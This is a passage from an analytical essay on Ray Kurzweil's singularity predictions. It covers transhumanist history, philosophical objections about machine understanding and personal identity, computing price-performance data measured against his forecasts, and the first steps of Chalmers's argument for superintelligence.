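The Extropians brought these ideas together. Max More and Tom Morrow started *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, using a word coined as the opposite of entropy. More wrote the first definition of transhumanism in its modern sense. The institute's mailing list probably mattered more than its magazine, because many people first met transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. In 1998 Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which they meant to be more academically respectable and open to people of any politics. That year a group that included several Extropians also debated Vinge's singularity. Their essays, collected as *comments on Vinge's Singularity*, already contain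 dates between 2020 and 2050, warnings about religious overtones and doubts that the change would be sudden.

When Kurzweil promoted *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in San Francisco in January 1999, the Extropians in the audience heard little new. Mike Linksvayer told the mailing list that Kurzweil had been very reasonable, with "no hint of 'gee whiz'". He said he would recommend the book to someone new to the subject but probably would not read it himself. Another subscriber, phoenix (1999), complained that Kurzweil counted 32 doublings of computing power in the previous century and now seemed to expect about fifty more by 2050.

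### A timetable, a mechanism and a promise

Earlier transhumanists had mostly argued that people could and should enhance themselves, but Kurzweil predicted that they would and said when. He explained this with his law of accelerating returns, which made merging with machines look like the next stage of a trend anyone could see in the price of computers.

Bostrom's history, published in the same year as *The Singularity Is Near*, shows how transhumanist scholars used Kurzweil's work. Bostrom cites Kurzweil for evidence of exponential growth in several technologies. He also lists Kurzweil, Moravec, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and himself among people who had given reasons to expect human-level AI by 2050. But he says that transhumanists disagree about the singularity, and that their programme does not depend on superintelligence, nanotechnology or uploading, because better drugs, prostheses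 and genetic screening would be enough to make it relevant.

For general readers the attraction was more personal. Kurzweil wanted to send tiny robots through the brain's capillaries, both to scan the brain and to replace the signals from a person's senses with those of a virtual world, without surgery. The robots would also connect the brain to outside hardware in billions of places, multiplying its hundred trillion connections by a million. In his 2024 book, according to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, he also predicts that people will back up their brains and so be able to survive the failure of their bodies.

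He also expects medicine to keep his readers alive until then. In 2024 he told a conference audience that by 2029 a diligent person would get back a full year of life for every year that passed, a threshold called longevity escape velocity. When someone asked whether anyone in the room would live for five hundred years, Kurzweil answered "Absolutely", according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) by the science writer Adam Becker, a critic of Kurzweil.

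*The Singularity Is Near* sold 255,000 copies and appeared in 17 languages, so it brought these ideas to a larger audience than any mailing list could reach. Transhumanists also influenced Kurzweil, who quoted More's "Principles of Extropy" in the book.

### Singularitarians, summits and a university

Mark Potts, an Extropian, coined the word "singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept of a singularity. In 2000 Yudkowsky redefined it as someone who worked to bring the singularity about for the world's benefit, and he co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to do that work. At first he wanted to hasten superintelligence, but within a year he had begun to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent, and he turned to the problem of how to ensure that it would be. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil used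 the word much more broadly, for anyone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life.

The institute made the singularity a subject for public argument at its yearly Singularity Summit, held from 2006 to 2012. Kurzweil, More, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the sceptical cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter all spoke at the first one, at Stanford University. In 2008 Kurzweil co-founded Singularity University with money from Google, Autodesk and other technology companies. It was closer to a business school, and treated accelerating change as an opportunity for which its students should prepare. Executives, doctors and investors paid as much as $25,000 for a course on promising technologies, according to Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*.

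### Transhumanists who disagreed with him

Yudkowsky criticized Kurzweil four years before they shared a stage, in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (2002), a message to a mailing list. He wrote that Kurzweil was "a man with an idea" when the movement needed people with a cause, and that if Kurzweil's curves are inevitable, nobody can speed up the singularity or make it safer. Yudkowsky also thought Kurzweil had missed the point of superhuman intelligence. He had once asked Kurzweil why machines thinking a million times faster than people would not accelerate technology, and Kurzweil replied that they were another reason to expect Moore's law to stay on course. Yudkowsky concluded that Kurzweil's singularity was just ordinary technological progress, with superintelligence as one of its products. He still thought Kurzweil did more good than harm, because people who liked the safe version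 of the singularity might search for the word and find the Singularity Institute.

The criticism is too harsh in one respect, since Kurzweil does expect machines to redesign themselves in ever shorter cycles. But it is right that his account has a gap. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), an exchange between the two men, Kurzweil compared ethical and legal obstacles to stones in a river, which the water flows around. He pointed out that two world wars and the Great Depression had no lasting effect on his trends. He also agreed that technology could go badly wrong. On this view, people can influence what the singularity is like but can do almost nothing to change when it comes, and he said little about how they should use the influence they have.

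Max More rejected the idea that Kurzweil's singularity was inevitable. He expected a "surge", a historically rapid change from human to posthuman life that would come in stages, with different people at different stages at the same time. Long life would probably arrive before superintelligence. The surge would take hard work and some luck, and a war or a cultural revolt could stop it. He placed it between 2020 and 2100, with a best guess near the middle of the century. He criticised forecasters for ignoring economics, politics and habit, and noted that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity figures showed any benefit.

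Kurzweil replied that his laws implied at least a surge. That narrows the disagreement about speed, but one side still gives a range of eighty years and the other a single year. Max More has kept revising the idea. 33rd Square's *Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* describes ten scenarios he was working with by 2012. They combined five rates of change, from technological regression to a full singularity, with two ways of getting there, voluntary or authoritarian. One of his 2025 essays is titled *The Non-Singular Singularity*.

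David Wood, another transhumanist, also uses the word "singularity" but doesn't share Kurzweil's confidence that it will turn out well. In Mindplex's *Against Contractionism*, Wood predicts either global destruction or "sustainable superabundance", depending on whether transhumanist politics and education develop in time.

### Whether a machine mind would understand anything

The philosopher John Searle reviewed *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for The New York Review of Books in April 1999, using an argument he had first published in 1980. In it, someone who knows no Chinese is alone in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person follows the rules to match the characters by shape, and passes out answers so good that the people outside think they are talking to a fluent speaker. Yet the person understands none of the conversation. A computer also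 handles symbols by their form alone, so Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding. Times Higher Education's *Output* summarises this as the principle that syntax is not sufficient for semantics.

One answer, the "systems reply", is that the person is only part of the room, and the understanding, if there is any, belongs to the whole system of person, rules and paper. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, its defenders called this a simple distinction of levels. Searle responded that the person could memorise the entire rule book, so that nothing remained outside his head, and still not understand Chinese. Kurzweil replied, in an excerpt that Amara Angelica (2001) posted online, that Searle's argument would also prove that brains understand nothing, since no single neuron understands Chinese either.

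Kurzweil's reply succeeds against one step of Searle's argument. If a brain can understand although its neurons do not, then a part that understands nothing does not show that the whole understands nothing. But Searle thinks understanding comes from the biology of the brain, not from following rules. The brain produces understanding much as the stomach produces digestion, and a program that simulates a stomach digests nothing. Kurzweil has to assume that what matters is the arrangement of information. In the 2024 book he compares a mind to a picture file that looks the same on any disk, but this comparison already treats a mind as a kind of file, which Searle denies.

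No experiment can currently settle whether a machine is conscious, and Kurzweil more or less says so. He expects people to accept machines as conscious once machines show all the subtle signs that people associate with feeling, but he calls this a political and psychological prediction that science cannot verify.

The dispute has little bearing on whether machines will match people at intellectual work, since a machine could design better machines without understanding anything in Searle's sense. But it matters a great deal for the merger, because if Searle is right, an uploaded person would talk and behave as before but would not be conscious to experience the extra centuries. The neurobiologist Michael Hendricks told Becker that early, imperfect uploads that did have feelings might suffer horribly, since even slightly mismatched signals from the eyes and ears can make a person seasick.

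### Whether the person would survive

Even if the merged mind is conscious, it might be someone else. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warns that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you". People who enhance themselves radically could end their own lives without anyone noticing, including themselves. Kurzweil, who advises the brain-computer interface company Subsense, answers in the same article that expanding how they think is what defines humans. His answer is about the species and leaves open whether any particular person survives the expansion.

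He gives a more careful answer in an essay on personal identity. He argues that a person cannot be a particular collection of matter, because the body replaces its cells and molecules within weeks or months. The pattern lasts, like the shape water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. On this view, it should not matter whether the pattern continues in cells or circuits.

Kurzweil then gives a thought experiment that cuts against his own view:

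1. Someone scans him while he sleeps and builds a perfect copy, with all his memories.
2. The copy has his pattern but is not him, because he is still in bed and may not even know that the copy exists.
3. If the people who made the copy now destroy the original, he dies, even if no one else can tell the difference.
4. Replacing his brain a little at a time leads to the same result, a new Kurzweil and no old one. So gradual replacement must also be the end of him.
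5. But nature already replaces his matter a little at a time, and he seems to survive that.

He leaves the contradiction unresolved. The fourth step is the weakest, because two processes can have the same result but different histories. In gradual replacement, each stage grows out of the one before, and there are never two candidates for being Kurzweil. Someone who thinks this continuity is what matters can accept that people survive the turnover of their cells, and perhaps the slow addition of implants, but still hold that a scan followed by destruction kills them. This reply defends Kurzweil's idea that people could survive merging with machines, but rejects his idea that they could survive through backups.

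Another reply, drawing on Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is that identity is the wrong thing to care about. If a future person has my memories, character and plans, that may be as good as survival, even if there are two such people and neither is strictly me. This would make backups worthwhile again. But few people would calmly accept death because a copy was safe in the next room, and Kurzweil says he would object too.

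Neither reply fully answers Schneider. Cell turnover preserves the pattern, whereas the merger is supposed to change it, with the nonbiological part eventually doing most of the thinking. But a child becomes a very different adult without dying, so a large change is not necessarily fatal. Nobody has a principled way to say how much change a person can survive, or how fast it can happen. Bostrom noted in 2005 that transhumanists disagreed about whether a person would survive being uploaded.

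The problem is hardest in the case of Kurzweil's father, who died of a heart attack in 1970. Kurzweil has kept fifty boxes of his father's letters, music and bills, and hopes that an AI will combine them with DNA and other people's memories to create a convincing likeness. He accepts that one could say this would not be his father. His own thought experiment implies that it would not be, since even a perfect copy is a different person, and this copy would be assembled from fragments.

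### Implants, nanorobots and life extension in 2025 and 2026

Kurzweil's schedule for merging people with machines has slipped, though some of his dates are still ahead. Brain implants have made the most progress. Cochlear implants for deafness and stimulators for Parkinson's disease were already in use when he wrote his early books. Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded, put its first device into a person in January 2024 and reported twelve recipients in September 2025. The device lets people with paralysis control a computer by intending to move. This is valuable medicine, but it restores a lost ability and does not add intelligence. The device also has only about a thousand electrodes, while Kurzweil's merger needs connections in billions of places.

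Kurzweil conceded in 2024 that brain-computer interfaces were behind his schedule, and blamed safety concerns about testing them on people. He proposes testing them on simulated brains instead. Becker objects that simulating a brain would require the detailed scans that the devices are supposed to provide. Kurzweil's timetable puts those scans around 2030, but Becker reports that scans from outside the skull were not noticeably sharper in 2024 than in 2000.

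No patient has received the kind of nanorobot that Kurzweil describes, and chemists disagree about whether anyone could build one. In a published debate in 2003, the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley told Drexler that pushing molecules together mechanically does not make them react as desired. Bostrom wrote two years later that no published critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's technical work, but Drexler had never published a full design for critics to examine. Fraser Stoddart, who shared a Nobel Prize for molecular machines in 2016, told Becker that scaling down gears and engines was "never going to work", since matter behaves so differently at that size. Yet he expected doctors to use molecular machines eventually. His view makes nanomedicine plausible but does not support Kurzweil's robots or dates.

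Life extension has the clearest numbers. In 2009 Kurzweil said that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty, but it could not. Escape velocity means gaining at least one year of remaining life per year. US life expectancy at birth was 78.9 years in 2014 and 79.0 in 2024, a gain of about 0.1 years in a decade. The comparison is slightly unfair to him, because the average includes deaths from Covid-19 and drug overdoses, while his forecast is about people who look after their health. His forecast also depends on treatments that do not exist yet. But to meet his date for escape velocity, those treatments would have to be developed and shown to work within about three years, and showing that a treatment lengthens human life usually takes longer than that.

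### The rapture of the nerds

Critics have long compared the singularity with religion because so much of its promise concerns death. Becker thinks its real appeal is the hope of reducing every human problem and desire to computing. John Horgan argues in the *Scientific American* piece that clever people's belief in the singularity doesn't make it more credible, just as the faith of the clever Catholics and Buddhists he knows doesn't make resurrection more credible. In September 2026 Kevin Kelly told the historian Nils Gilman, in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (2026), that there was "something to 'the rapture of the nerds'". He said people expect AI either to make them immortal or to kill them all, with nothing in between, which he finds rather silly. Kelly, who is religious himself, expects gradual and uneven improvement that brings new problems at every step.

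The resemblance is real, and Kurzweil does not entirely deny it. When More raised it in 2002, Kurzweil suggested that people might have an inborn longing for salvation so that they would anticipate the singularity. There is no evidence for this. The simpler explanation is that he lost his father young and, like many of his readers, wants death to be optional. That wish may explain why the idea spread, and it is a reason to check his evidence with extra care. It does not show that the forecast is false, because people sometimes hope for things that then happen. Gilman applies the comparison equally to those who expect AI to cause human extinction, so it gives no reason to favor either prediction.

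More's version of the criticism is more useful because it concerns behaviour. He feared that people who expected others to bring about a "Future Rapture" on a particular date would stop taking responsibility for the future. He had already met advocates of very long life who apparently neither exercised nor ate well, because they trusted medicine to cure ageing in time. People who think about AI the same way would see little reason to build in the correctives Brand proposed.

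## Historical data on computing and technological change

Kurzweil predicted from his fitted curve that computing equivalent to a human brain, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, would cost 1,000 dollars around 2023. That date has passed, so anyone can check the forecast against real prices. His broader claim, that technology as a whole has been accelerating since life began, is harder to check because it requires first deciding what to count.

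### The machines behind the curve

The 49 machines in Kurzweil's 2001 series run from the calculating equipment of the 1890 US census to the personal computers of the late 1990s, and include the vacuum-tube computer CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election. The series in his 2024 book covers 1939 to 2023 and shows only the best price-performance at each date. According to *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay marking twenty years since his 2005 book, the 2024 series starts with Konrad Zuse's Z2 and ends with a Google chip, the TPU v5e.

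Kurzweil told the radio programme Science Friday that a constant dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second at the start of this series and 135 billion at the end. That is 54 doublings in 84 years, or one every nineteen months. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a blogger's review of the book, gets 18.4 months by measuring the printed chart. The reviewer found that the line was flat from 1978 to 1988 and took another five or six years to catch up. The last two points are Google chips that customers can lease but not buy, so their prices are estimates.

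The Yale economist William Nordhaus compiled an independent series on computing that goes back to the mid-nineteenth century. In *The Progress of Computing* (2001), he found that computing became perhaps ten times more efficient in the century before the Second World War, doubling about every thirty years. From 1940 to 2001, growth averaged 55 per cent a year, a doubling every 1.6 years. Kurzweil's formula gives much faster prewar growth, about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940 alone. AI Impacts notes in *Trends in the cost of computing* that the scale on one of Nordhaus's charts seems wrong by a factor of ten million, but a mislabelled scale would not change the growth rates.

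The disagreement about the distant past leads to different forecasts. Kurzweil saw his points bend upwards on a logarithmic chart and concluded that growth keeps speeding up. But a smooth curve drawn through all the points would also bend upwards if growth was slow before 1940 and fast but steady afterwards. The doubling time should have stayed near 1.6 years after 2000 if Nordhaus is right about the break, but should have fallen below one year by now if Kurzweil's smooth curve is right.

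*Trends in GPU price-performance*, by the AI data research group Epoch AI, covers 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. These chips were designed to draw images, but they do many simple calculations at once, which also suits neural networks. Their price-performance doubled every 2.46 years. The processors that AI researchers used improved somewhat faster, doubling every 2.07 years, while the highest price-performance available each month doubled every 2.95 years. For AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* gives a doubling time of 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3. Almost all of that gain came after mid-2024, when buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

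| Source | Hardware and period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 2001 curve | Value for 2000 | 1.2 years |
| Kurzweil's 2001 curve | Value for 2023 | 0.9 years |
| Nordhaus | Computers, 1940 to 2001 | 1.6 years |
| Epoch AI | Graphics processors, 2006 to 2021 | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI | AI chips sold, 2023 to 2025 | 1.7 years |
| Kurzweil's 2024 book | Best machines, 2005 to 2023 | 1.3 years |

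Kurzweil's recent doubling time is shorter than Epoch AI's partly because his series moves from one kind of machine to another, and each move can bring a jump. He would fairly reply that this is the point of his argument about paradigms, but his own figure is still well above 0.9 years. Epoch AI lists five earlier studies of price-performance, none of which found a doubling time shorter than 1.5 years. The doubling time on Kurzweil's curve has been below 1.5 years since about 1982.

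### What 1,000 dollars bought in 2023 and 2026

The answer depends on what counts as a calculation. Engineers usually compare graphics cards by their speed with 32-bit numbers, which Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) describes as accurate to about seven decimal places. AI chips run faster with less precise numbers, often 8-bit ones, which work well enough for neural networks. Kurzweil assumed that the computers of the 2020s would mostly do simple neural-network calculations, so the 8-bit figures are arguably the fairer test.

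The table uses theoretical peak speeds. For the two AMD gaming cards, it uses launch prices of $269 and $299. For the other chips, it uses Epoch AI's estimates of price in 2025 dollars and of speed in bit-operations, with the speeds divided by eight.

| Chip | Precision | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Shortfall from 2 × 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD RX 7600, released 2023 | 32-bit | 8.1 × 10¹³ | 250 times |
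| Nvidia H100, bought in 2023 | 8-bit equivalent | 6.3 × 10¹³ | 320 times |
| AMD RX 9060 XT, released 2025 and still on sale in 2026 | 32-bit | 8.6 × 10¹³ | 230 times |
| Nvidia GB300, its best-selling AI chip at the end of 2025 | 8-bit equivalent | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 110 times |
| Google TPU v6e, at Google's own cost | 8-bit equivalent | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 44 times |

Inflation accounts for some of the shortfall. Kurzweil made the forecast in 2001, when 1,000 dollars bought about as much as 1,700 or 1,800 dollars did in 2023. Adjusted for inflation, the 2023 gaming card falls short by a factor of about 140. Kurzweil's curve passed the card's level in about 2017, so by that measure hardware was six years behind. The delay until hardware reaches 2 × 10¹⁶ will be longer, because real progress is slower than the curve. A factor of 140 is just over seven doublings, which would take until about 2035 at 1.7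 years each or 2041 at 2.5 years each.

The gap is also widening. The formula gives 1.1 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second for 2026, ten times its figure for 2023, whereas the newer gaming card is only 6 per cent better value than the older one. Gaming cards are an unfavourable comparison because chipmakers now put much of their effort into AI hardware, but the GB300 is still about 600 times below the curve.

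Not everyone accepts that the curve has failed. *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* added the RX 7600 to Kurzweil's original chart and concluded that the trend had continued "essentially unabated". The conclusion is understandable from that chart, because the formula climbs 21 powers of ten between 1900 and 2023, so a hundredfold shortfall takes up about a tenth of the height and looks like ordinary scatter. But for someone who wants to know when a particular amount of computing will be affordable, that shortfall means a wait of more than a decade.

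*The Moore's Law Update for 128 Years* (2024), an investor's extension of the same chart, shows how the choice of points can make the trend look stronger. It includes only record-setting machines and omits what its author calls "thousands of invisible dots below the line". Its latest chips work with 8-bit numbers, so part of the growth comes from doing less work in each calculation, and one point is a prediction for 2026. Even with these choices, the chart shows a 10²¹-fold improvement in 128 years, an average of one doubling every 22 months.

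Kurzweil can still say that 1,000 dollars bought a brain's worth of computing in 2023, but only because he has lowered his estimate of the brain's computing power. According to *Will our children become cyborgs?*, his 2024 book puts it at 10¹⁴ calculations per second, which is 1/200 of the figure in the 2001 essay. The Google chip he cites exceeds that level. On Science Friday he said only about a trillion (10¹²) were needed. The lower estimates may well be better, since nobody knows the right number. But meeting the forecast after lowering its target two-hundredfold is no evidence that the curve was right.

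### Whether Moore's law ended by 2019

Moore's law continued past 2019, when Kurzweil had predicted it would end, and manufacturers kept adding transistors to chips. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has 80 billion transistors. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman attributes the recent gains in AI hardware partly to rising transistor counts and partly to designs specialised for AI. In 2024, Kurzweil still described transistors reaching their physical limits as a future event.

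This mistake helps his wider argument in one way, since the old paradigm lasted longer than he expected. But the changeover he predicted has not been tested. Carbon nanotubes did not replace silicon, and the lead in price-performance passed from Intel's general-purpose processors to Nvidia's graphics chips and then to chips built only for neural networks, all of which are integrated circuits. Designers gained speed by giving up flexibility, and they can do that only until a chip is as specialised as it can usefully be.

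### The chart of milestones

The data on computing cover about a century. To show that acceleration is much older, Kurzweil opened his 2005 book with a chart of events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both scales are logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line, from the origin of life at the top left, two billion years before the first complex cells, to the personal computer at the bottom right, fourteen years before the Web.

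A line like this means that the gap after each event is a fixed fraction of the time from that event to the present. Suppose a list contains events from 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 years ago. The gaps are 90,000, 9,000 and 900 years, always nine-tenths of the earlier event's age. Gaps that shrink in this way add up to a finite time, so infinitely many events would fit before a fixed date. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, an article in the Journal of Big History, therefore treats the milestones as a hyperbolic curve with a true mathematical singularity. Kurzweil's exponential curves have no such point, so the chart is poor support for them even if every event on it is sound. Because he measures time back from the present, the line also has to head towards the year in which he drew it.

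Human memory can produce the same line without any acceleration. Suppose a town has had one notable event every year for a thousand years. A local historian might list every event from the past ten years, a tenth of those from the ninety years before that, and a hundredth of those from the nine hundred years before that.

| How long ago | Notable events | Events listed | Typical gap on the list |
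|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 years | 10 | 10 | 1 year |
| 10 to 100 years | 90 | 9 | 10 years |
| 100 to 1,000 years | 900 | 9 | 100 years |

Plotting the list Kurzweil's way gives a rising line, with gaps between entries of about 1, 10 and 100 years at about 5, 50 and 500 years ago, even though the town's history has not sped up.

Another problem is that some of Kurzweil's biological events mark the origins of successively narrower groups that include humans: mammals, primates, the superfamily Hominoidea, the family Hominidae, the genus *Homo* and *Homo sapiens*. Narrower groups are younger, so their origins cluster towards the present. Tracing a magpie's ancestry through birds, songbirds and crows would produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone is not evidence of an approaching singularity.

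Kurzweil expected critics to say that he had chosen the events to fit his argument. He plotted fifteen lists of events together, including ones from Carl Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and pointed out that they all show the same acceleration. Disagreements about dates spread the points more widely around the trend line but do not change its shape.

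Theodore Modis, the physicist and business forecaster who compiled the lists for two articles of his own, disagrees. Modis (2006) says in *The Singularity Myth* that he tried to find independent sources but did not succeed very well. The biochemist Paul Boyer gave him one list without dates, so Modis supplied them himself. Another list consisted of Modis's own guesses. The other twelve lists influenced both his dates and his guesses. One source was a homework assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period with its own dates. Kurzweil then added a fifteenth list, the average of thirteen of the others.

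Modis writes with some irritation and admits that he gave up on the book at about page 150, but he is the best source on where his own data came from. Even fifteen truly independent lists would not settle the matter. Averaging removes errors that differ between authors, but not errors they share. Fifteen historians of the imaginary town could pick different events and still agree on an acceleration that never happened. A better test would be to draw the same chart from histories written in 1800 or 1900. If the trend lines in those charts point to 1800 and 1900, the apparent acceleration comes mostly from what the people making the lists remember.

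Some of the acceleration in the chart is surely real. Writing, printing and computers each made it quicker to spread and build on ideas, and it is implausible that the first billion years of life contained forgotten inventions as important as these. The date of a singularity depends on how much of the acceleration is real, which the chart cannot show.

The milestones have also failed as a forecast, at least if the trend line is taken literally. Modis returned to his data twenty years later in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* and noted that the exponential trend predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018. Counting from the internet in 1995, those gaps are roughly 13, 7 and 3 years, and if they had kept halving, they would have shrunk to nothing in the early 2020s. Modis saw no milestone in any of the three years, while his preferred S-curve put the next one around 2033.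 Other people might count the smartphone or deep learning, but nobody's list has the endless run of milestones that the trend required by now.

### Why early data hide the ceiling

Modis thinks Kurzweil's deeper mistake is to believe in exponentials at all. In his view, everything that grows follows an S-curve. In its general form, the logistic formula behind the lily-pad table is:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

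X is the quantity at time t, M is its ceiling, a sets how fast it grows, and t₀ is the midpoint, when it reaches half the ceiling. Long before the midpoint the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve is almost the same as a plain exponential:

E(t) = M e^(a(t − t₀))

Dividing one by the other gives a simple result:

X/E = 1 − X/M

The S-curve falls below the exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has reached, so at 10 per cent of the ceiling it is 10 per cent lower. The price-performance of real computers scatters much more widely than that. If the data are uncertain by a factor of two, the S-curve doesn't fall clearly below the exponential until it reaches half its ceiling.

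The ceiling is even harder to estimate from early data. The exponential can also be written as M e^(−at₀) × e^(at), so the early points fix the growth rate a and the product M e^(−at₀), but not the ceiling M and the midpoint t₀ separately. A higher ceiling with a later midpoint fits equally well. For something that doubles every eighteen months, making the ceiling a thousand times higher delays the midpoint by about ten doublings, or fifteen years, and barely changes the early part of the curve.

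In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Modis proposed a rule of thumb that a growing quantity starts to seriously affect society at about a tenth of its ceiling. Anything already making headlines should therefore grow only about seven to fourteen times further. He supported the rule with S-curves for American oil, world population and the number of transistors on Intel's chips.

These curves have forecast poorly. He allowed for at most an eightfold increase in transistors per chip. The Intel chip he was waiting for in 2012 had about 3 billion, so his ceiling was roughly 25 billion. Ten years later, an Nvidia chip had more than three times that many. (The Nvidia chip is larger and of a different type, but these differences don't account for the gap.) His oil curve was well past its midpoint, so yearly production should have kept falling, but by 2018 fracking had raised output above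 its 1970 peak. He also forecast that internet use would level off at 72 per cent of Americans and, for the time being, at 33 per cent of people outside the United States and the European Union. By 2024 about two-thirds of the world's population was online.

Modis set several of his ceilings too low, while Kurzweil, who placed the ceilings beyond 2045, expected far too much progress on his curve by 2023. Both made forecasts that their data could not support. Fracking is a good example of Kurzweil's claim that a new method can take over when an old one runs down. Modis replies to the general claim that a chain of S-curves is itself bounded by a larger S-curve. This is probably true in a finite universe, but it doesn't show when the larger curve will level off.

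In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, Bess objects that exponential growth soon becomes absurd. Kurzweil wrote that the world would repeat the twentieth century's progress in fourteen years, and then again in seven. Bess keeps halving the time, and after fifteen rounds the whole century's progress takes eight hours. But this misreads Kurzweil's rule. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, the fifteenth repetition takes about eleven months, which is startling but not absurd. Bess makes a stronger point with a nuclear chain reaction, in which the number of splitting atoms really does keep doubling, but the doubling helps to end itself by using up the fuel or causing an explosion that blows the fuel apart.

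Kevin Kelly objects to the idea of a "knee" because every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment just before take-off. His objection applies even if no ceiling is near, and Kurzweil's books support it. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that technology was beginning to reach the knee of the curve, and nineteen years later he wrote that "in the early 2020s we entered the sharply steepening part". People living on such a curve would always feel that change was about to explode, so the feeling is no evidence about when it will happen.

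### Technologies that stopped accelerating

A chart of transport speeds drawn in 1970 could have shown a run of paradigms as long as Kurzweil's five for computing, but that run then stopped. Within about 150 years, railways, cars, propeller aircraft, jets and rockets had each taken over from something slower, and people had reached the Moon. *Halfway to the Singularity* points out that ordinary passengers travel no faster than they did when jets arrived some seventy years ago. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound but lost money, and it retired in 2003 without a successor. The speed record for a crewed jet aircraft dates from 1976.

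*Singularity review repost* (Crooked Timber, 2012) describes the reviewer's wait for a copy of Kurzweil's book to arrive from the United States by sea. The reviewer's great-grandfather would have waited about six weeks for a steamship, and surface mail was no faster a century later. Over the same period, international communication went from the telegraph to the internet.

Homes have followed a similar course. By the end of the 1970s, three-quarters of American households had a washing machine and a colour television, and the microwave oven was the only main modern appliance not yet widespread. Transport and appliances kept improving steadily in other ways, such as car safety, but the law of accelerating returns predicts that improvement will speed up.

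In 2001 Kurzweil claimed that the law "applies to all of technology", though he thought it easiest to measure in information technology. The 2024 book states it for "information technologies like computing". The narrower version is much easier to defend, because engineers can make a transistor thousands of times smaller and it will still store or switch a signal, using less material and energy. Transport can't improve in the same way, because passengers stay the same size and moving them through the air faster takes more energy.

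Kurzweil expects the gap in the pace of improvement between computing and other fields to narrow as more fields turn into information technologies. His best example is DNA sequencing, whose cost has fallen by more than 99.99 per cent. But his singularity also depends on implants, clinical trials and factories, and some of the steps involved are more like passenger transport, which has improved slowly, than like shrinking transistors. If those steps stay slow, speeding up the others will do little to shorten the whole process.

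### How well trends predict in general

Anyone arguing from a single curve can choose a convenient example. Nagy, Farmer, Bui and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, instead collected costs and production figures for 62 technologies, from chemicals to computer hardware. They tested six forecasting rules by fitting each one to the data available at each past year and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. One was a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936. Under this rule, cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production doubles.

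Wright's law predicted costs best, with Moore's law close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production tends to grow exponentially, and when it does, both predict the same costs. But Moore's law attributes progress to the passage of time, as Kurzweil tends to, whereas Wright's law attributes it to making more of a technology, so progress would slow if people stopped buying it.

In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2016) worked out how far such forecasts should be trusted. They treated the logarithm of cost as a steady trend plus a random shock each year, and tested the model on 53 technologies. In its simplest form, with unrelated shocks of typical size K, the expected squared error of a forecast is:

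K²(τ + τ²/m)

Here τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks, and m is how many years of data it uses. The first term grows because shocks accumulate. The second grows faster because a small error in the estimated trend compounds every year. With 25 years of data and yearly shocks of 15 per cent, a typical error is a factor of 1.4 after five years and nearly 3 after twenty-five. Farmer and Lafond found that the full version of the model fitted past forecast errors well across very different technologies.

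Their results support part of Kurzweil's method. Costs in many industries do fall exponentially, and extending those trends gives better forecasts than assuming that little will change. But Farmer and Lafond tested a constant rate of improvement, without the ever-shorter doubling times that Kurzweil added. For computing, a constant rate would have given the better forecast. Someone in 2001 who applied Nordhaus's steady 55 per cent a year to Kurzweil's own value for 2000, 2.5 × 10⁹ calculations per second for 1,000 dollars, would have predicted 6 × 10¹³ for 2023. The gaming card of that year provided 1.4 × 10¹⁴ after adjustment for inflation, so this forecast would have been too low by a factor of about 2.4, while Kurzweil's was too high by a factor of 140.

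## Whether self-improvement speeds up or slows down

Past price trends come from a period when people did nearly all the research. Kurzweil expects machines to take it over, and his forecast then depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. Good argued that better machines would design better machines, but he did not say how much better. Philosophers have since worked out what his argument has to assume, and economists have reduced much of the disagreement to one number, which they can try to measure.

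### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, gave Good's idea its most careful statement. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, separates three levels of machine intelligence. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. Superintelligence is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

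1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be superintelligence soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be superintelligence before too long.

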